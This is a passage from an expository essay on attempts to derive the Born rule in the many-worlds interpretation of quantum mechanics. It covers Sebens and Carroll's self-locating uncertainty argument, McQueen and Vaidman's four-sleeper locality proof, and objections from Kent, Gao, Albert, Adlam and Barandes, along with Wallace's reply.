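The down result, the diamond and the spade each have a weight of 1/3 under both wirings, so Alice's credence in each of them cannot depend on the wiring. Under wiring B all three occur together in branch 3, so the three credences must be equal. Under wiring A they occur in three different branches, so each of those branches must have a credence of 1/3. Two of them are up branches, so her credence in up is 2/3, as the Born rule requires.

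The method extends to any amplitudes whose squares are fractions. With the 10%-90% beam splitter, the larger branch divides into nine parts, and each of the ten equal parts gets a credence of one tenth. For irrational squares, Sebens and Carroll assume that credence varies smoothly with amplitude. In a shorter companion paper, *Many Worlds, the Born Rule, and Self-Locating Uncertainty* (2013), Carroll and Sebens write that the Born rule is then "simply a matter of counting", although one may count only parts of equal amplitude.

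Much of the mathematics follows an earlier derivation by the physicist Wojciech Zurek, whose argument also relied on rearranging the environment. Sebens and Carroll think Zurek failed to explain what the probabilities were probabilities of, and they use self-locating uncertainty to explain this. In *Decoherence, Branching, and the Born Rule in a Mixed-State Everettian Multiverse*, Chua and Chen (2023) extended the argument to universes whose fundamental state is a density matrix.

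Sebens and Carroll call their derivation provisional because it depends on the quantum version of the principle. They restrict the general principle to changes that create no further copies of the observer in the environment. By their own account, however, Bob's measurement increases the number of Alices, and they admit that this could conceivably matter. Dawid and Friederich (2019), in *Epistemic separability and Everettian branches*, deny that the quantum version is a special case of the general principle. They argue that only the empirical success of quantum mechanics, including the Born rule, can motivate the quantum version. Tappenden (2017), in *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation*, warns that a critic may accuse Sebens and Carroll of stipulating the result they wanted.

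Using the reduced density matrix also risks circularity, because textbooks justify it by showing that it yields the right measurement statistics, which assumes the Born rule. Sebens and Carroll instead justify it on the ground that the matrix of an isolated system is enough to determine how that system will evolve. This is a reason to regard the matrix as a physical description, but they concede that they have not shown it to be the only suitable one.

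### Sleeping Beauty and very large universes

A stronger form of the principle adds that it should not matter where or when the possible locations are. Exchanging Dr. Evil's moon base with its perfect replica on Earth changes nothing, so he must give the two equal credence. Indifference therefore holds for copies within one branch, but not for branches with different amplitudes. One attraction of Sebens and Carroll's account is that a single principle explains why the two cases need different treatment.

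In quantum Sleeping Beauty, where Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails, the stronger principle leads to the thirder answer. The Monday wakings after heads and after tails are equally credible because their branches have equal amplitudes. The two wakings after tails are equally credible because they differ only in when they happen. Each of the three wakings therefore has a credence of 1/3.

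Sebens and Carroll then change the experiment so that tails leads to a second spin measurement, which decides whether Beauty wakes on Monday or on Tuesday. She now wakes once in every branch. The heads branch has a weight of 1/2 and the two tails branches have weights of 1/4 each, so her credence in heads is 1/2. Peter Lewis had argued that believers in many worlds must treat the two experiments alike, but the principle gives a different credence in each. In *Quantum Sleeping Beauty and the Multiverse*, Carroll calls this a rare case in which the quantum version of a problem is easier than the classical one.

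The same reasoning applies to a universe so large that an observer has exact duplicates far away in her own branch. Each duplicate, like each of Beauty's wakings, gets the full weight of its branch, and that weight is then divided by the sum of the weights of all the duplicates. Suppose one branch has a weight of 0.9 and contains one such observer, while another has a weight of 0.1 and contains ninety. The sum is 0.9 + 9, or 9.9, so an observer should be about 91 per cent confident that she is in the second branch.

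The physicist Don Page had argued that the Born rule is not enough in a universe with duplicate observers, because an observer who is about to measure a particle does not know which duplicate she is, and the duplicates' particles may be in different states. Sebens and Carroll average the Born probabilities over the duplicates, weighting each by her credence that she is that duplicate. Their formula fails when the total weight is infinite. This can happen in some models of cosmic inflation, if the number of observers in a branch grows faster than the branch's weight shrinks.

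### One observer or two?

The derivation needs two Alices before she looks. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty*, asks why we should believe that there are two. Since Alice's state is the same in both terms, we can take it outside the brackets:

|Alice ready⟩ (√(1/2)|detector up⟩|surroundings up⟩ + √(1/2)|detector down⟩|surroundings down⟩).

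The two formulas are equal, just as 2×3 + 2×5 equals 2×(3 + 5). Carroll and Sebens say that the longer one describes "two copies" of the observer, "one in each branch". Kent replies that at this stage only a symbol on paper has been duplicated. He finds it simpler and more natural to say that there is one observer, who has not yet interacted with the particle or the detector and has nothing to be uncertain about.

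Kent also asks what the uncertainty could be about if branches are vague. Sebens and Carroll agree that the theory does not settle how to divide the quantum state into branches. Yet Alice is supposed to be ignorant of an objective fact about which branch she is in. If physicists may choose how many branches to recognise, the number of Alices seems to be a matter of choice too.

Kent also raises a difficulty with relativity. If a measurement splits distant observers at once, he asks in which reference frame this happens, since observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. If the split travels outward at the speed of light, some unexplained influence must carry it. He also asks whether observers merge again when branches recombine. Even an objective rule for dividing the state into branches would not satisfy him, because it would then be simpler to suppose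 that nature picks one branch at random, with Born rule probabilities, and that only this branch is real.

### The unopened notebook

McQueen and Vaidman accept Kent's objection to this derivation but not to self-locating uncertainty in general. Their story of the professor and the closed notebook shows where they draw the line. When the notebook lies straight whatever the result, the state is

√(1/3)|up written inside⟩|professor sees straight notebook⟩ + √(2/3)|down written inside⟩|professor sees straight notebook⟩.

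The professor's state, like Alice's, is the same in both terms, so this is the case of absent uncertainty. His state differs between the branches only in the tainted and clean cases, where the student turns the notebook or the building. McQueen and Vaidman conclude that the observer in Sebens and Carroll's derivation has not split, and that the derivation assigns probabilities where none exist.

Letting Alice split does not repair the derivation. Suppose she is in the state "ready-up" in one branch and "ready-down" in the other, which are physically different states in which she does not know the result. The argument about the detector still works, since ready-up goes with up and ready-down with down under both wirings. But the argument about the display fails because wiring 1 pairs the heart with ready-up and wiring 2 pairs it with ready-down, so the joint reduced density matrix of Alice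 and the display differs between the wirings. The principle then does not require her credence in a heart to stay the same, so the proof cannot continue.

McQueen and Vaidman use this result to answer the argument from reaction times. Suppose Alice's eyes have split and her brain has not. If she is her brain, there is still only one of her. If her eyes count as part of her, there are two Alices, but they are in different states, so the proof fails as before.

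The argument also reverses Vaidman's early remark that the pill is "hardly necessary" because the world branches before anyone knows the result. Sebens and Carroll built their account on that interval between the branching and the observer learning the result. By 2018 Vaidman no longer thought a difference somewhere in the laboratory was enough. He thought the observer's own body must differ between the branches without the observer being able to tell, which requires something like the pill and the two rooms.

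### Sebens and Carroll's defence

Sebens and Carroll knew that the state could be factored. In their longer paper they give both formulas and then adopt global branching, the view that when the quantum state branches anywhere, everything in it branches, including observers the event has not affected. On this view, people on Earth split constantly because of events in the Andromeda galaxy.

Sebens and Carroll argue that it would be arbitrary to say that only the systems that change can split. Some small part of a detector may remain in the same state in every branch, and whether it has split would then depend on whether we treat it as a piece of the detector or as a system of its own. They add that the two Alices, though identical now, will soon develop independently, which makes it reasonable to distinguish them already. They respond to the worry about relativity by arguing that the number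 of copies may depend on the reference frame, but the credences do not, because distant events leave an observer's reduced density matrix unchanged.

Other writers on many worlds reject global branching. *Everettian Branching in the World and of the World* (2024) follows Wallace in holding that branching need not be global. According to *Reformulating Bell's Theorem* (2020), global branching appears to violate local causality, since one experimenter's measurement instantly splits another far away. McQueen and Vaidman call global branching ad hoc, and ask why distant events should be irrelevant to Alice's credences if they can split her. In *Global Branching and Everettian Probability*, Gao (2025) argues that it also removes information the derivation needs. When two experimenters share entangled particles and one of them measures, global branching gives the other a definite local state in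 each branch, without the amplitudes that fix the Born probabilities.

The charge of faster-than-light influence is weaker if global branching is only a way of describing the state, which seems to be Carroll's view. SelfAwarePatterns' *The nature of splitting worlds in the Everett interpretation* (2021) reports that Carroll was asked on his podcast whether the split is instantaneous or spreads at the speed of light, and answered "it's up to you". But this view makes Kent's question about vagueness harder to answer. If it is up to us whether Alice has split, it is hard to see what fact she doesn't know before she looks.

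In *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (2019), Tappenden proposes that before Alice looks, one mind spans both branches. This would allow for a single observer while keeping the probabilities, and he considers it a less arbitrary basis for Sebens and Carroll's rule. However, it requires an unusual theory of mind and gives up their picture of two Alices, each with a definite location.

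Sebens and Carroll's argument is easier to defend in Vaidman's two-room case, because the sleeper really has split and the stronger form of their principle applies directly. If the branches have equal amplitudes, exchanging the two identical rooms changes nothing, so each sleeper should assign a credence of one half to being in each room, just as Dr. Evil should in his case. Unequal amplitudes remain a problem because dividing the heavier branch by altering only its environment does not split the sleeper inside it, at least by McQueen and Vaidman's standard, so she cannot assign separate credences to the parts. For this step, McQueen and Vaidman's own proof relies on a principle of locality.

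## From the pill to the Born rule, and whether the step can be justified (2018 to 2026)

McQueen and Vaidman start their proof with branches of equal amplitude and then merge some of them far from the sleeper, so that nothing near the sleeper changes. They therefore do not need to divide the sleeper's heavier branch.

### Four sleepers

A particle is in an equal superposition of three small wave packets at places A, B and C, which lie at equal distances around a large circle:

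√(1/3)|a⟩ + √(1/3)|b⟩ + √(1/3)|c⟩.

Alex sleeps at A, near a detector. If the detector finds the particle, attendants carry him from a "ready" room to a "found" room that looks the same inside. Otherwise they leave him where he is. Bob at B and Charlie at C have the same arrangement. The measurement produces three branches, and in each branch exactly one of the three men is in a found room. When Alex wakes, he is uncertain only about which room he is in, and he would remain uncertain even if he knew the complete quantum state.

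Rotating the circle by a third of a turn puts each man in the next man's place and leaves the physical situation unchanged. McQueen and Vaidman conclude that all three should be equally confident of being in a found room. Since exactly one of them is, the three credences must add up to 1, and each is 1/3. Adding different people's credences also requires assuming that Alex is as confident that Bob has moved as Bob is himself, which is a mild assumption because they have the same information.

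Now suppose that nobody looks for the particle at B or C. Instead, physicists steer those two wave packets to a beam splitter, where they interfere and leave as a single packet heading for D. A fourth man, Daniel, sleeps there under the same arrangement. The state is now

√(1/3)|a⟩ + √(2/3)|d⟩.

There are only two branches, so branch counting raises Alex's credence to 1/2. But nothing has changed at A. The reduced density matrix of that region, leaving out the particle and the detector, is the same as before:

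⅓|Alex found⟩⟨Alex found| + ⅔|Alex ready⟩⟨Alex ready|.

McQueen and Vaidman appeal here to local supervenience, the principle that what happens in a region depends only on the quantum description of that region and its immediate vicinity. If this principle holds, Alex's credence must still be 1/3, which leaves 2/3 for Daniel, and both values agree with the Born rule.

The same method gives the Born rule for other amplitudes. For the 10%-90% beam splitter, one starts with ten equal packets and merges nine of them. The unmerged packet keeps its probability of 1/10, so the merged packet has 9/10. In general, merging M of N equal packets gives a probability of M/N. Irrational values follow if probability varies continuously with amplitude. To cover spin measurements, McQueen and Vaidman transfer the superposition from the particle's spin to its position and then measure where the particle is.

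McQueen and Vaidman also give a version of the proof for collapse theories. In those theories, a measurement at B can instantly change the state at A, so local supervenience fails and the proof relies instead on the impossibility of faster-than-light signals. Suppose Alex tests 900 particles. If merging the distant packets raised the probability at A from 1/3 to 1/2, he would find about 450 particles instead of 300, and could tell from the count what his distant colleagues had done. McQueen and Vaidman conclude that collapse theories have no special advantage in deriving the Born rule.

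### Does locality apply to credences?

In the many-worlds version, it is less obvious what would go wrong if Alex's credence rose to 1/2. After 900 tests, region A contains a descendant of Alex for every possible count, whether or not anyone has merged the distant packets. Branch counting would change how confident Alex should be of having a particular record, but not the records themselves, so the locality of the Schrödinger equation is not enough to rule out branch counting. The proof must also assume that Alex's correct credence is one of the things that "happen" at A.

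McQueen and Vaidman acknowledge that if events in A could not confirm Alex's probability, there would be no reason to suppose that local supervenience covers it. They answer that Alex can repeat the experiment many times and compare his results with the Born rule, as physicists do in our own world. But such results support the Born rule directly without showing that locality applies to credences, and a reader who already accepts the rule because of them does not need the proof.

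Chua and Chen restate the locality step as the claim that distant wave packets should not influence the credences that agents ought to assign. This version closely resembles Sebens and Carroll's Epistemic Separability Principle. *Reformulating Bell's Theorem* suggests that a ban on faster-than-light signalling would be enough, as in the collapse version. This ban is weaker than local supervenience but raises the same difficulty, because sending a signal to Alex means changing the probabilities of his results, and so the ban applies only if his results already have probabilities.

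Locality alone would not select the Born rule. Alex could ignore the distant branches and count only his own two rooms, which would give him a credence of 1/2 both before and after the merger. Bob and Charlie could do the same, but the three credences would then add up to 3/2. The requirement that the credences add up to 1 excludes this rule.

### Gao's inconsistency argument

In *Can Self-Locating Uncertainty Ground the Born Rule?* (2025), Gao objects that the proof relies on two incompatible descriptions of the observer. Alex can wonder which room he is in only if he has split, and each of his descendants is then in a definite, or "pure", state. The matrix with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 is "mixed", and Gao holds that a mixed matrix applies only to an observer who has not split. That observer would belong to every branch and, as Kent argued, would have nothing to be uncertain about.

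The two rooms show why this does not follow. The matrix describes region A, not one of Alex's descendants. It is mixed because Alex has split and is in the found room in one branch and the ready room in the others. If he had not split, his state would be the same in every branch and the matrix for Alex alone would be pure. Gao obtains a pure state for each descendant by considering one branch at a time. That is a legitimate description of the branch, but the whole region can still be described by its own matrix.

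Gao anticipates an appeal to separate locations and answers that the observers in such set-ups are distinct from the start, so they do not branch. Alex, Bob and Charlie are indeed distinct from the start, but the proof also splits each of them between two rooms, and Alex's uncertainty comes from this split.

Another objection is that an observer who has seen "up" can be certain of seeing "up" again if she repeats the measurement at once, whereas the mixed matrix would still give her a probability of one half. But Alex uses the mixed matrix only before he looks. Once he sees that he is in the found room, he can drop the other term, just as a card player rules out the other cards after turning one over.

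Gao's argument does not reveal an inconsistency, but a descendant who knows that his own branch has a definite state can fairly ask why the weights in a description of both rooms should determine his credence. Local supervenience implies only that his credence cannot depend on anything else. Vaidman does not appear to have published a reply. In a follow-up, *Can Self-Locating Uncertainty Exist in a Branching Universe?* (2026), Gao questions whether a branching observer can meet the conditions for having self-locating uncertainty.

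### Captain Kirk

David Albert's objection applies to self-locating probabilities whatever their values. Vaidman quotes it at length in *Probability of Self-Location in the Framework of the Many-Worlds Interpretation*. In the example, Captain Kirk steps into a faulty transporter, which creates two Kirks on the planet below, one in blue and one in green. Both arrive with their eyes closed, and each wonders which Kirk he is. In the quantum version, the result of an electron spin measurement determines the colour of Kirk's outfit.

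Albert calls probabilities of this kind "irreducibly indexical", meaning that nobody can state them without words like "I" and "here". A scientist could say only that experiments confirm the theory for her, and that it is true of the world centred on her. Albert thinks this would badly damage the aim of describing the world objectively. He sees no reason to accept that when there are "flat-footedly mechanical ways" of solving the measurement problem.

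Vaidman first replies that in the quantum story Kirk, like the professor with the closed notebook, has not yet split, because the colour of his outfit has not affected the part of his brain that supports his awareness. To create two Kirks, the transporter must send him to different places, for example left in green and right in blue.

This answer depends on an operational account of the self. Vaidman identifies an agent with the smallest part of the brain that contains information about the agent's current experience, together with its position. There are two agents only if a local physical interaction could tell them apart before they open their eyes. A referee asked why position is special. If the planet's mosquitoes were attracted to blue, only the Kirk in blue would hear buzzing, and the two Kirks would differ without changing position. Vaidman agrees that there would be two of them,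 but calls their uncertainty tainted, because a Kirk who knew about the mosquitoes could work out his colour. Position is special because two Kirks can be in different places while having exactly the same experiences.

Vaidman then uses bets to give the probability its meaning, defining it by the price of a ticket. An outsider who could see the outfits might offer each Kirk only the losing bet, so Vaidman requires each Kirk to choose his colour himself and keep the choice secret.

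Vaidman accepts that these probabilities are subjective and that nobody outside the branches could check them, but he denies that this weakens the evidence for the theory. An observer in any branch has the same experiences as an observer in a single world where the corresponding collapses took place, so he thinks both can learn the same things from their experiments. He also accepts that a physical theory would have to include a law about the expectations of sentient beings, which he calls a radical change. He prefers this to the alternatives because they involve randomness or action at a distance.

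### Postulate or theorem?

Vaidman has presented the Born rule both as a postulate and as something he can prove. In *Quantum Theory and Determinism* (2014), he sketched the argument from three symmetric places but wrote, "I feel that we do need to add some postulate." In their paper, he and McQueen offer a "proof" and say that its status depends greatly on the status of its principles. According to *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025), Vaidman argued in 2020 that it is simpler to postulate the rule than to derive it from constraints on rational belief.

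These statements are compatible. The Born rule follows from the quantum formalism together with symmetry and locality, provided that both principles apply to credences, but not from the formalism alone. In 2025 Vaidman wrote that the Schrödinger equation is equally consistent with a law that gives every world the same probability. Experience contradicts that law. On this view, the derivations show that the postulate is plausible, but a postulate is still necessary.

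Zhang (2026), in *Summing to Uncertainty*, reaches a similar conclusion about five other derivations, including those of Zurek and of Deutsch and Wallace. Each must assume additivity, meaning that the probability of a combined outcome is the sum of the probabilities of its parts. Zhang proves that additivity does not follow from requiring that the total probability be 1, or from requiring that a result's probability not depend on what else one measures. McQueen and Vaidman's proof is not among the five, but it also uses additivity when it treats the credences for three exclusive possibilities as parts of a whole.

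### Pure and superficial uncertainty

Emily Adlam, a philosopher of physics at Chapman University, denies that any principle of this kind can determine what the sleeper should believe. In *Against Self-Location* (2024), she distinguishes two kinds of self-locating uncertainty. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has superficial uncertainty, because the world might be one of several ways and in each she wakes at one particular time. Her credences can reflect whatever determines how long people sleep. Uncertainty is pure when all the possibilities belong to a single world that the uncertain person could know completely, as they do for Dr. Evil and his duplicate. Adlam counts the whole many-worlds universe as one world, so the sleeper in Vaidman's two rooms has pure uncertainty.

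Adlam argues that bets cannot give pure credences a correct value. Suppose someone makes five copies of a woman and keeps them in comas for a year. The copies are numbered 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and each receives food in proportion to her number. When they wake, each must bet on her number. If they want as many copies as possible to win, they should all bet on 1, because two of them have it. But if they care about each copy in proportion to her body mass, and the heaviest outweighs the two lightest together, they should all bet on 10. Once they have decided how much each copy matters, their credences have nothing further to be right or wrong about. Vaidman's definition of probability by ticket prices faces the same problem.

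Adlam also responds explicitly to McQueen and Vaidman's symmetry principle. If someone drops a needle on a wooden floor without looking, every angle is equally likely. If they aim at the cracks between the boards, some angles are more likely than others, although the floor and the needle are the same. The relevant symmetry is therefore the symmetry of the process that produces the result. A process produces Alex's two descendants, but no further process places "him" in one of them, so the symmetry of the circle has no bearing on which one he should expect to be.

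McQueen and Vaidman compare branch counting to the reasoning of a blindfolded person who is dropped at a random point in America and considers every state equally likely. This is clearly a mistake, since Texas is much larger than Rhode Island. But it is a mistake because the person was dropped at random, and the many-worlds interpretation has no equivalent of that random drop.

Adlam considers an argument against this view and credits it to McQueen. If none of the observers who share my experiences is a simulation, I can be certain that I am not one. If one in a thousand is, it seems I should still be nearly certain. Adlam replies that my certainty in the first case rests on the ordinary claim that experiences like mine are incompatible with being a simulation. In the second case that claim is false, not nearly true. The reply is consistent, but it allows me to be 99 per cent confident that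 I am the one simulation in a thousand. Readers who find this unreasonable will think that some pure credences are better than others, even though nothing selected the observer. They would still need a reason to prefer squared amplitudes to a count of branches.

### The case against any derivation

*Against Many Worlds* (Adlam and Barandes, July 2026) extends the argument to every way of adding the Born rule to the many-worlds interpretation. Adlam and Barandes consider three: stating it as a basic law, deducing it from other principles, and inferring it from past experience.

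Adlam and Barandes object to making what they call the "Vaidman Rule" a basic law. The basic laws of the interpretation describe only the universal quantum state and how it changes. Branches, detectors and observers are larger structures that emerge through decoherence and have no sharp boundaries. Adlam and Barandes argue that one cannot assign properties to such structures by postulate, just as someone who has derived tables and chairs from chemistry cannot add an axiom that they are all yellow.

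The comparison is inexact because chemistry already determines the colour of a table, which would make the axiom redundant or false, whereas the Schrödinger equation does not determine anyone's credences, so a rule about them cannot conflict with it. But the rule is then a norm for belief rather than a description of nature, and Adlam and Barandes ask what one could say to a sceptic who declined to follow it. Vaidman can cite experimental results, but he has already accepted that his law is of an unusual kind.

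Adlam and Barandes argue against deductions from symmetry using a jar of 100 marbles, 43 of them red. The fraction of red marbles is 43 per cent, but there is no 43 per cent probability of anything until someone draws a marble. In the many-worlds interpretation, they argue, all the branches exist and nothing draws one of them. They also compare the situation to a dartboard at which nobody throws darts. The board's symmetry does not help to predict where a dart will land, because none is thrown.

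The third way is to expect Born rule frequencies in the future because we have seen them in the past. Adlam and Barandes object that in a branching universe every possible past is followed by every possible future. Most branches do not continue the pattern, and dismissing them as improbable would assume the rule. McQueen and Vaidman had considered a related worry about "maverick" worlds, where laboratory results happen to violate the Born rule. They reply that physicists there could still discover the rule from other phenomena, such as the color of the sky, which is blue because air scatters blue light with a much higher amplitude than red. In worlds where such phenomena also violate the rule, they doubt that life or a reasonable physical theory would be possible. This explains how observers with one set of odd results could correct their mistake, but not why an observer whose results have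 been normal so far should expect them to stay normal.

In *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (August 2026), Wallace rejects this way of judging the interpretation. He does not discuss Adlam and Barandes's paper, but he cites earlier work by Adlam and by Albert as examples of philosophers using their own assumptions to overrule a successful science. He compares them to somebody who rejects relativity because it conflicts with a theory about the passage of time.

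Wallace argues that no rival theory yet reproduces the full range of quantum predictions, particularly those of quantum field theory, and that quantum mechanics without collapse leads to many worlds. He says that if collapse-free quantum mechanics is correct, objective probabilities are squared amplitudes, or at least depend on them. Because philosophers have never agreed on what objective probability is, he sees this as a discovery about probability, not a gap in the theory. Like other defenders of many worlds, he holds that branches have no definite number, even approximately. He also considers self-locating uncertainty ubiquitous, because nearly all our beliefs outside fundamental physics concern our own branch. McQueen and Vaidman also call it ubiquitous, but their everyday examples are of the tainted kind, and they regard the clean kind, on which their proof relies, as rare.

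Wallace counts the success of quantum mechanics in favour of many worlds. Adlam and Barandes point out that without the Born rule the theory would lose much of its empirical content, including predictions that experiments have confirmed to thirteen decimal places. The many-worlds interpretation can therefore claim that success only if it can account for the rule. Wallace's chapter identifies probability with squared amplitude and leaves the detailed defence to his earlier book. Adlam and Barandes do not think that adding the rule by hand would explain the observed frequencies, even if every existing rival were worse. In that case, they say, physicists should start again.
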